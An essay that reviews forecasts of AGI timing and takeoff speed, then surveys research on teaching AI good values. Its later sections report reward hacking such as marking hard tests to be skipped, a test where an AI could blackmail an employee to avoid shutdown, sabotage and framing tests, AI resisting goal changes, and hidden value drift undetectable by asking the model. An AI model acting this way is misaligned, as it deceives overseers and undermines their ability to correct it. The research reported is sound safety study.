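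Moravec was about right on hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to have enough processing power to match the brain in the 2020s, and a gaming graphics card from 2020 could do roughly 10^14 simple operations a second. The robots he predicted have been slower to arrive. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected that by 2010 robots as big as people, with some of the cognitive abilities of a lizard, would vacuum, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He predicted a freely moving machine with human intellect for 2040.

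His calculation also left out training. At 10^14 operations a second, his $1,000 computer would need about 160,000 years to train Grok 4. The forecast looks good partly because companies turned out to be willing to spend billions.

Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who made similar calculations around 2000, both predicted AGI in the late 2020s. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the *AI 2027* forecasting group, credits the method with "a surprisingly good track record" compared with what most people were saying at the time. The record looks worse if one includes Moravec's failed forecasts from the 1970s.

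### What went wrong in Cotra's forecast

Cotra's 2020 report put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050 and gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent of the weight. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the report in March 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thought most of it had held up, since progress had come from larger data centres and effective compute had been a sensible way to measure it. But he thought the median date now looked about 20 years too late.

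Alexander relied on work by John Crox, who in 2025 compared the assumptions of Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. They were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, but they ignored that training runs would get longer. Their big mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, when they had improved by about 200 per cent.

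Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 70 per cent a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she thought researchers would make faster progress on a narrow, well-defined test than on a goal as broad as transformative AI.

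In the worked example, 70 per cent a year would have given a date around the start of 2034, compared with 2036 at her 30 per cent and 2030 at the measured 200 per cent. So her adjustment accounts for about two years of the error, and the paper for more than three. Alexander's explanation is that image recognition was by then an easy task with few improvements left to find, while there were still many to find in the most advanced AI.

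When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, the model's date for transformative AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander noted that this matches what people in the field now expect. Both are still forecasts, though, and transformative AI hasn't arrived yet. Events have refuted Cotra's growth rates, but they can't refute her median date unless transformative AI arrives before then. They do suggest she was overconfident, since she gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now favour.

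The corrected rates count against Cotra's version of the lifetime anchor. She estimated a requirement of 10^27 FLOP with 2020 methods, or 10^28 after discounting the lowest values. At the actual rates of growth, developers would have passed the first figure around the end of 2023 and the second a year later. Grok 4 used only 500 lifetimes of raw computation, but efficiency had tripled each year for five years, making that equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. By late 2026, nothing like a second Industrial Revolution had followed. Companies may be slow to put AI to use, and efficiency gains on today's tests may not apply to everything a transformative AI would have to do. Still, Cotra seems to have been right to give this anchor little weight as a forecast for deep learning.

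### Cannell's forecast and the models of late 2026

In 2022, Cannell made a bolder forecast, giving a 75 per cent chance of AGI by 2032. He estimated the compute used in a human lifetime at 10^25 FLOP, worked out similar figures for various animals, and extended the trend in training compute to see when it would pass each one. He expected AI to be about as capable as ravens between 2016 and 2024 and as people between 2026 and 2032. He thought scaling up existing models might not be enough, but that researchers would find the missing ideas once they could afford to test them.

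GPT-4's training computation passed 10^25 FLOP about three years before Cannell's window for human-level AI opened, but GPT-4 could not do most people's jobs. The window has been open for less than a year, so it is too early to judge the forecast, though the models of late 2026 give some evidence of its accuracy.

One of the more demanding tests is the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects. Judges decide whether an AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, reports a score of 41.3 per cent for that model. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 per cent.

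AI's work still fell short on 59 projects out of 100, a failure rate that would soon put a freelancer out of business. The index also leaves out all manual and in-person work. But the score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in only 13 months, and Cannell's window has six years left. His forecast looks much more accurate than one that put human-level AI in 2050.

His theory fits less well with the models' uneven abilities. He ranked brains and networks on a single scale of total computation, but the ranking of models in 2026 depends on the test. Fable 5.2 beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on both coding tests in Anthropic's table but scored lower on business workflows, with 51.4 per cent against 53.9. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on its index and led in mathematics, but not in software engineering. Between Fable 5.1 and 5.2,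 the score on a simulated robotics test rose from 27.6 to 64.9 per cent, while the score for computer use rose only from 83.5 to 89.3.

Byrnes sets a much higher bar for AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he wrote that it should be able to think up a business, found it and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Few people could do that alone, but groups do, and he would let the AI work in groups too.

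### What success at this scale proves

Cannell regards language models as the best confirmation of his 2015 theory, because AI began to match people at about the time its training compute matched a brain's. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he called GPT-4 "proto-AGI" and argued that a brain's lifetime computation is a rough guide to how much a successful training run will need.

In 2020, Cotra estimated that training transformative AI would take from about 10^27 FLOP, based on the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, to 10^41 FLOP, based on the computation done over the whole of evolution. Models became broadly useful when trained with somewhere between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, at or below the bottom of that range. Brain-based reasoning still deserves some credit, because someone who had ignored the brain would have had little reason to guess so low.

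However, the match is loose. Plausible estimates of lifetime compute differ by a factor of 10,000, and AI has reached human level at different tasks with very different amounts of computation. AlphaGo beat professional Go players with 5 × 10^20 FLOP. GPT-3 had mastered grammar at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP was not enough to replace most professionals. The range of estimates is so wide that AI was almost bound to reach human level at some important ability within it.

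The models also had the help of far more text than anyone could read. If a network had reached adult ability with one lifetime's computation and experience, that would be good evidence that it learns about as well as a brain. Developers have instead shown that a network can gain much of that ability with much less computation per word and vastly more words, most of them written by people who had already worked things out. Byrnes thinks language models get their power almost entirely from imitating that text. If so, the similarity in total computation is partly a coincidence.

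A better test of Cannell's theory would be a system that learned mostly from its own experience. If it became generally capable at around 10^25 FLOP, knowledge taken from humans could not explain the result.

### The case for gradual progress

How much computation AI needs also affects how suddenly it will improve. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this from 2008. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself so quickly that it would be far ahead of everyone else within weeks or even hours. He called this "FOOM". He thought algorithms mattered much more than hardware, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind as smart as a person's. Hanson thought the abilities of superintelligent machines would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". Both take time to build up, and many companies can do so at once.

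*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviewed about 700 pages of the debate and scored the predictions that events had tested. Hanson did somewhat better. He was right that computing power would drive progress, that AI designs would become more alike, and that developers would find it easy to reuse each other's improvements. He also correctly predicted that an AI would need an enormous amount of knowledge, but his worst mistake was to back Cyc, a project whose staff typed in millions of facts and rules by hand, as the way to supply it. Yudkowsky correctly predicted that Cyc would fail and that AI would come before brain emulations.

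Cannell reaches Hanson's conclusion by treating the limit on an AI's intelligence as the product of three factors: the money or energy available, the computation each unit of that provides, and the intelligence the software gets from each operation. For AI to improve by a factor of thousands in a few weeks, one of these factors would have to jump too.

Cannell calculated that an AI could not improve rapidly just by taking over more hardware. He estimated that the world then had under a million high-end AI chips, which together could do about 10^26 FLOP a day. If training human-level AI takes 10^26 FLOP and each further step takes ten times as much as the last, an AI that seized every chip on Earth would still need ten days for the next step and 100 for the one after. This limit is much weaker now, because by 2026 a single data centre, Colossus 2, had more computing power than Cannell had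 estimated for the whole world. He could reply that everyone else has more computing power too, so an AI would have to be that much better to leave them behind.

He argues that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years searching for ways to build a mind and kept arriving at similar solutions in unrelated animals. Researchers then arrived at neural networks as well. He therefore doubts that software thousands of times better remains to be found, and he counts each year without a leap as further evidence.

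Each year without success is rather weak evidence that no such method exists, though. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the method exists and, if it does, a one in 15 chance that researchers will find it in any given year. After a year without success, the probability that it exists should fall only to 48 per cent. After five such years, it should be about 41 per cent.

### The case for a sudden jump

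Byrnes thinks the method exists because the human cortex already uses it, though nobody knows how it works. He expects somebody to work it out, probably between 2030 and 2050, and he doesn't expect language models to reach superintelligence first.

He also expects it to need very little computation to run. He guesses that human-level AI could be trained from scratch with a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022, by which he means GPT-4. That is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of the lowest estimate used earlier for lifetime compute. Ten H100 chips running at full speed could do this training in 23 days. Colossus 2 could do it in about 13 seconds if the work could be divided among all its chips.

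This is why he expects a jump. The world would already have far more computing power than the new method needed, so progress wouldn't have to wait for companies to build data centres. He thinks it might take at most two years and 30 person-years of research to get from a method that hardly anybody takes seriously to superintelligence. He compares this to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing itself. It took a lot of work to get the program to the level of a good human player, but very little more to get it far beyond that.

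He answered the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable method by pointing out that the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved despite a $1 million prize. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI, which fits his point that an insight can stay hidden for a very long time before someone finds it. AI's role in the proof fits less well with his expectation that language models would be no more than useful tools for finding the next method, on a par with a search engine.

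A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* makes the best case against him. Early versions of a new method are usually inefficient. If the first one needed 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, only companies with large computing clusters could run it, and they would use it for AI research well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. They could also combine it with language models, which would make the jump in ability even less sudden. The commenter adds that Go programs took years to pass through the range of human skill, and that going from a skilled player to far above the best humans took roughly 30 to 300 times more computation.

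That last figure makes little difference if Byrnes is right about how much compute is needed. 300 times his requirement is only 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than GPT-4 used, and Colossus 2 could perform that many operations in a little over an hour at full speed. The disagreement is about how inefficient the first working version will be. Byrnes expects researchers to fix most of the inefficiency while the method is still obscure.

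His earlier writing suggests that stage could last years. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, he guessed that turning rough research code for a brain-like algorithm into polished, large-scale software would take three to six years, after which a full training run might cost less than $10 million. So the two years described in *Foom & Doom 1* could come at the end of several years of slow progress that only specialists had noticed.

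Progress could also speed up without any hidden method if AI takes over AI research. One of the forecasters behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would come within a year of AI fully automating a company's coding, and a 60 per cent chance that it would come within three years. Gradual progress can also be fast. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold in 13 months, and that rise took place in public, over several models from competing companies.

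### What would tell them apart

| What to watch | If content and computation do most of the work | If there is a cheap brain-like method |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable systems | They come from companies with huge data centres | One comes from a small group with a few chips |
| Projects unlike anything in the training data | Language models get better at them by degrees | Language models keep needing people to step in |
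| A new learning method's first years | It needs large clusters and is useful long before it matches people | It does little of interest until shortly before it overtakes everyone |
| Competitors | They catch up within months | They fall far behind |

So far the evidence fits the middle column. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high as the next best model on the Remote Labor Index, but a rival was within seven points of it on most of the other tests. Byrnes would expect the same results, since he accepts that language models improve fairly smoothly and thinks the jump will come from something else.

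The second row is the most useful for now because Byrnes has made a definite prediction about it. If language models start and run a large company without help, he is wrong about their limits. If they stop improving at such projects while their exam scores keep rising, his view becomes more likely. The result in the first row, a system that learns to talk and reason from a child's amount of experience on less than 10^23 FLOP, would settle the matter in his favor by showing that the low-compute method exists. By Byrnes's reckoning, it would also leave very little time to prepare.

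## Whether good values can be taught by upbringing

Parents have a lot of practice at raising reasonably decent people. In 2015, Cannell used the comparison with baby emulations to argue that if AI will have the same kind of mind as a child, all the techniques for raising humans safely should work on it too.

Teaching an AI good values through upbringing would take more than a machine that learns as a brain does. A child's character depends on its upbringing and on how human children respond to being praised, scolded or loved. Most of the dispute is about whether a machine would respond the same way.

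### How a selfish learner could come to care about others

Cannell worked out a mechanism in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. His AI starts out selfish, with two main drives, curiosity and *empowerment*. Empowerment is a wish for control over its surroundings, which researchers measure as the amount of information an agent's actions carry about what it will observe later. If a toddler has four buttons that each light a different lamp, its choice determines which of four things it will see, and its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the buttons are broken, its empowerment is zero. An agent that wants more empowerment will look for working buttons, and later for skills, money and allies.

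A parent is usually more useful to a small child than anything else in the room, so a learner that wants control has good reason to work out what other people want. A learner that constantly predicts its surroundings will do so anyway. Cannell thinks a machine that grew up among other agents would learn to do this without special effort from its designers.

But an AI could use its knowledge of what people want to exploit them as well as to help them. So Cannell adds another step, in which the AI's predictions of what others want become its own goal. In the simplest version, the AI pursues a weighted average of everyone's wants. Suppose two housemates each rate having a window open at +3 and a third rates it at −9. With equal weights, the average is −1, so the AI shuts the window. The result depends on the weights and on whether one person's 9 represents as strong a preference as another's.

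The AI also has to locate these predictions, which don't exist when training begins and could form anywhere among billions of artificial neurons. Cannell thinks evolution solved this with the crude innate detectors described earlier, which find learned circuits that are active at the same time. As a shortcut, engineers could raise one AI, find the circuits that represent other agents' wants, and build a trimmed copy into the next AI as a guide. That AI should change from selfish to altruistic by the end of its development.

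*Blog post review*, a partly sympathetic essay on the plan, doubts that an AI's goals will be so easy to replace, and expects the AI to resist if developers wait too long. Developers have to wait until the AI is clever enough to understand people before they change its goals, but a cleverer AI is better at resisting.

People's long-term wants are hard to predict, so Cannell would have the AI aim mostly at increasing their empowerment. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes objected that such an AI would want people to keep their options open and never use them. Cannell replied that designers could set a date. An AI that tried to give people as much choice as possible in 2048 wouldn't care what they did with it in 2049. Byrnes accepted that this solved that problem, but he still worried that the AI might remove people's desire for friendship if a system of automatic contracts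 gave them more control. Cannell thought a cautious definition of "humanity" would stop it from changing people that much.

In this plan, growing up among others teaches the AI what they want, but engineers still have to make it care.

### Children who turn out badly

One critic of Cannell's 2015 argument wrote that parents can't reliably raise even human children to turn out well, and put the failure rate at 2 to 5 per cent. The critic argued that if a small genetic difference can make someone a sociopath however kind the parents are, the much larger differences between a machine and a child could have the same effect. Cannell answered that civilisation survives despite having sociopaths. He also proposed that developers raise candidate designs in simulated worlds, see how they treat others, and copy only those that behave well.

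The first answer is weaker for software that a company can copy. If 3 per cent of people are dangerous, the other 97 per cent can restrain them. But if a company makes a million copies of one AI that has a 3 per cent chance of being dangerous, there is a 3 per cent chance that all million are dangerous. Testing reduces this risk only if it can distinguish a decent AI from one pretending to be decent.

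Parents have the same difficulty. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* discusses a story that psychologists tell about a child who is punished for stealing. The child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". Both lessons produce the same behaviour as long as the parents are watching.

### What a child brings to its upbringing

The best-known objection to raising an AI like a child is Yudkowsky's *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title comes from a science-fiction story in which a captain pries off the lever that makes an enemy ship dematerialise, so that he can use it on his own ship. Yudkowsky thinks loving parents are like that lever. They affect a child because evolution gave children complicated machinery for responding to kindness. People notice the parents because parents vary, and overlook the machinery because nearly every child has it.

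Yudkowsky adds that a conditional response takes more machinery than an unconditional one. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather must be able to grow fur, sense cold and link the two. By the same reasoning, it is harder to build an AI that becomes nice if its parents are nice than one that is simply nice. An AI built to maximise the number of paperclips would still do so after a loving childhood. The human machinery can also lead people who feel cheated of status or possessions to hate those responsible, and he doubts that programmers would want to write that in.

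This objection applies to the kind of AI Cannell expected, an artificial network that learns as a brain does. It wouldn't apply to a literal emulation of a baby's brain, which would include the machinery, including the parts that produce grudges. Cannell answered that his machine would have a simple innate reward system to start it learning values from adults. That system is only part of the brain, so copying it can't be harder than copying the whole brain, but a company might build the learning part first and attach whatever rewards made it profitable.

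Byrnes, who thinks innate drives come from the steering part of the brain, agrees with Yudkowsky that life experience is not enough to teach good values. He points out that people sometimes raise wolves or chimpanzees in loving families from birth, and that somebody often loses a limb as a result.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes thinks that an AI without innate social drives could watch kind people forever and learn only how kindness works. He gives the example of seeing a man named Ahmed in a queue for ice cream. An observer with no social drives learns that queueing leads to ice cream, and joins the queue only if it wants some. It may also work out what Ahmed wants, but that doesn't require caring about him, since hunters do the same with the animals they kill. Most people also feel sorry for Ahmed if he looks sad, or find the queue more attractive if they admire him, and Byrnes thinks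 these reactions depend on innate drives.

A reader suggested that children might absorb kindness from their culture, as they absorb the assumptions built into a language. Byrnes replied that there is no culture where people are kind because it has never occurred to them to be mean. Kindness is a choice, so it depends on what a person wants. This is a good answer to the idea that kindness is just a habit, but it is less convincing against the reader's other suggestion, that early imitation might help shape the drives themselves.

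### Designing the drives

Byrnes proposes combining the right innate social drives with the right life experience. Designers would have to understand human social drives well enough to write them as code, then decide which ones to include. Leaving out jealousy to improve the AI might also remove its desire for fairness, because a sense of fairness may develop from the same reactions.

Byrnes expects about 30 innate social reactions, and guesses that Cannell expects about five. They disagree less about the work involved, since Cannell also thinks reverse-engineering and testing these instincts would be a big research project. *Blog post review* accepts that people mostly learn altruism, but points out that nobody knows how much this learning relies on nudges from the genes, and that the right nudges may have taken evolution half a billion years to find.

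Experience would still matter. Byrnes mentions feral children and a notorious Romanian orphanage as examples of upbringing gone badly wrong. He thinks a loving family would probably work for an AI that already had the right drives, but raising it that way might be impractical. If the AI learned 1,000 times faster than a person, it could get 20 years of experience in about a week, but 5,000 hours of live conversation with its parents would take nearly seven months. He would instead have the AI learn mostly by watching people.

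Even an AI with human drives might not stay well behaved once it became very powerful. Children depend on adults, and adults depend on one another, so behaving decently is usually in their interest. Byrnes warns against assuming that an agent that cooperates in the 95 per cent of situations where this serves its interests will also cooperate in the other 5 per cent. For a very powerful AI, cooperation might fail to serve its interests in far more than 5 per cent of situations. Another of Cannell's critics said that nobody could safely raise a human who could increase their own abilities exponentially and live without society.

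Cannell replied that people's power depends on what they know, so developers could limit what a young AI learns. He wrote that a million clever, evil people with only medieval knowledge would hardly be dangerous. Such limits make an AI's childhood safer, but the AI will eventually need modern knowledge to do useful work.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues instead that developers don't need an AI whose long-term goals people would be happy to see pursued to the limit, especially while AI has only intermediate abilities. An AI that does a company's accounts honestly and has no plans for the world could be safe even if its values are rather odd. The essay acknowledges that the worry about more powerful systems is serious.

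### Raising a language model on better stories

Language models are an unusual test of whether upbringing can teach good values, because no desire drives their imitation of people. A child is more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does. Pretraining makes a model produce whatever a person would probably have written next, with no admiration involved. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

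Language models pick up a good deal of considerate behaviour from text, although nobody programmed them to respond to kindness. This is close to the "miraculous contagion" of kindness that Yudkowsky wrote doesn't happen to an AI, but he had in mind an AI whose goals someone had programmed separately. Pretraining gives a model no such goals.

If models get their behaviour from text, better text should make them behave better. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first model got ordinary text, and the second got text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary text mixed with about 1 per cent invented documents, such as news articles and science fiction. AIs behaved badly in one model's invented documents and well in the other's.

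The models then answered 4,174 questions in which an AI has to choose between a good action and a tempting bad one. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Questions covered by the invented documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
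| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples improved answers even to questions the documents hadn't covered, while the bad ones did not make those answers worse. The researchers then gave all four models the same training as assistants. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one with ordinary text. Even the model with bad examples did better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

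However, picking the right answer in a quiz is easier than behaving well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a test of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's older reasoning models. OpenAI trained the model on about 340 million tokens of these documents, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

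The good and bad documents still affected the model's answers to the quiz, though less than Tice and colleagues had found. They made no consistent difference in more realistic conversations and tasks, including impossible coding problems that tested whether the model would cheat. In conversation, models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as one trained on neither, perhaps because the documents made them more alert to the whole subject. OpenAI used about a sixteenth as much of this text as Tice and colleagues and added it only after pretraining, so using more of it or adding it earlier might work better.

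### Bad lessons that spread

Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. A model is "misaligned" when it acts against what people want from it.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers to general test questions from zero to 40.7 per cent. The model's score on an honesty test fell from 56 to 46 per cent. Pushing its activations towards a pattern associated with honesty reduced the share of misaligned answers only to between 21 and 24 per cent.

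One plausible explanation is that a pretrained model can play many characters, and a character who gives reckless financial advice is also likely to be careless or malicious about other things. Parents worry about bad company for a similar reason, but few people become generally dishonest from reading bad investment tips.

The damage is also uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before the narrow training helped predict how well it would answer particular questions afterwards, so the outcome depends partly on the model's initial state. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can misbehave in entirely different ways.

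Reinforcement learning can teach a model bad behaviour without showing it any examples of that behaviour. In *reward hacking*, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by marking a difficult test of its code to be skipped. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related DeepSeek models on the same tasks and finds substantially more hacking in R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The paper also cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which hacking sometimes appeared alongside deception and behaviour resembling sabotage.

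A model might learn one such trick, or it might learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests. The researchers used extra documents to give versions of each model contrasting beliefs about the grader. These beliefs affected the behaviour of the models trained to hack more than that of the original models. This is close to the child's second lesson, because a model that pursues whatever the grader rewards will behave well only while the grader rewards good behaviour.

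### Explaining the reasons

Anthropic has written a constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character and values it wants them to have. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the company trains models on it. The three main tests tempt an AI to misbehave. In one, an AI reading a company's emails learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In another it can sabotage research, and in the third it can frame someone for a crime.

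The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over the three tests, after different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more explicit ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Showing the model the right action helped much less than showing it the reasons. Training on advice worked best, even though the user faced the dilemma in those examples and the AI faced it in the tests. It also needed 3 million tokens, while examples of temptation needed 85 million to do as well. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

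In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Many of the stories showed an AI coping well with criticism or an awkward conversation, and had nothing to do with blackmail.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that reasons can change what a model learns from the same examples. They trained two copies of a small model on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a love of America. The first then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

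They then used this method in tests like Anthropic's, which tempt models to misbehave. Reading an explanation of the principles and then training on examples reduced misbehaviour from 68 to 5 per cent in one model, and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Training on examples that included reasoning, without the reading, reduced it only to 48 and 14 per cent. With enough examples, though, the second model did about as well without the reading.

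Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the principles. After training on bare rules, one model twisted the rules to justify harmful actions 20 per cent of the time. More detailed rules reduced this to 12 per cent, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2 per cent.

### When later training pulls the other way

These lessons can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a model chose ships for trading voyages. It first read 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair principles. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

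The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the dispatcher put profit ahead of the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

In a separate experiment, the model practised only five of the charter's seven rules. Reading about the charter raised the model's compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent. A second model improved only from 26 to 37 per cent. So principles carried over to situations the models hadn't practised, but not reliably.

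Replacing the practice examples with reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence further. In a version that answered without reasoning first, reading about the charter raised compliance by 8 points, compared with 34 points when the model learned from examples. A version that did reason often considered the charter's principles, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the more profitable ship.

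Kutasov and colleagues got a better result, since the benefits of the constitution survived reinforcement learning and even grew. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced what the constitution had taught, whereas OpenAI rewarded correct reasoning, and Baines and colleagues rewarded choices that fitted either motive. Written principles seem to last better when later rewards support them. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their own method would stop a model from learning to hack if its training encouraged hacking.

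### Systems that learn mainly from reward

Byrnes thinks language models behave fairly well because nearly everything they do comes from imitation. He illustrates this with made-up numbers for a difficult proof. A random network might write the proof with probability 10^−50, and a pretrained one with probability 0.1 per cent. Training on people's preferences might raise this to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30 per cent. Pretraining then accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the probability rises, and the later stages mostly select among behaviours the model already had. In the text the model learned from, people who act kindly are usually not plotting a betrayal, so a model that imitates them usually isn't either.

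He expects this protection to weaken as developers rely more on rewards for results, because lying and cheating sometimes get results. A brain-like AI that learned without imitation would have no such protection. It could read Claude's constitution and understand exactly what Anthropic wanted, but this would be one more fact about the world, like Ahmed's place in the queue. It would care only if its reward system made it care, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write such a system. He argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that a superintelligence would differ systematically from today's language models even if it came out of research on them.

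No one has built a broadly capable AI of this kind, so the experiments on language models can't settle whether he is right. The reward-hacking findings fit what he expects, since training for results made the models behave worse. But in Anthropic's experiments, rewarding harmless behaviour made them behave better, so much depends on what developers reward. All of these models had first learned from an enormous amount of human text, and nobody knows whether the same rewards would produce decent behaviour in a system that hadn't.
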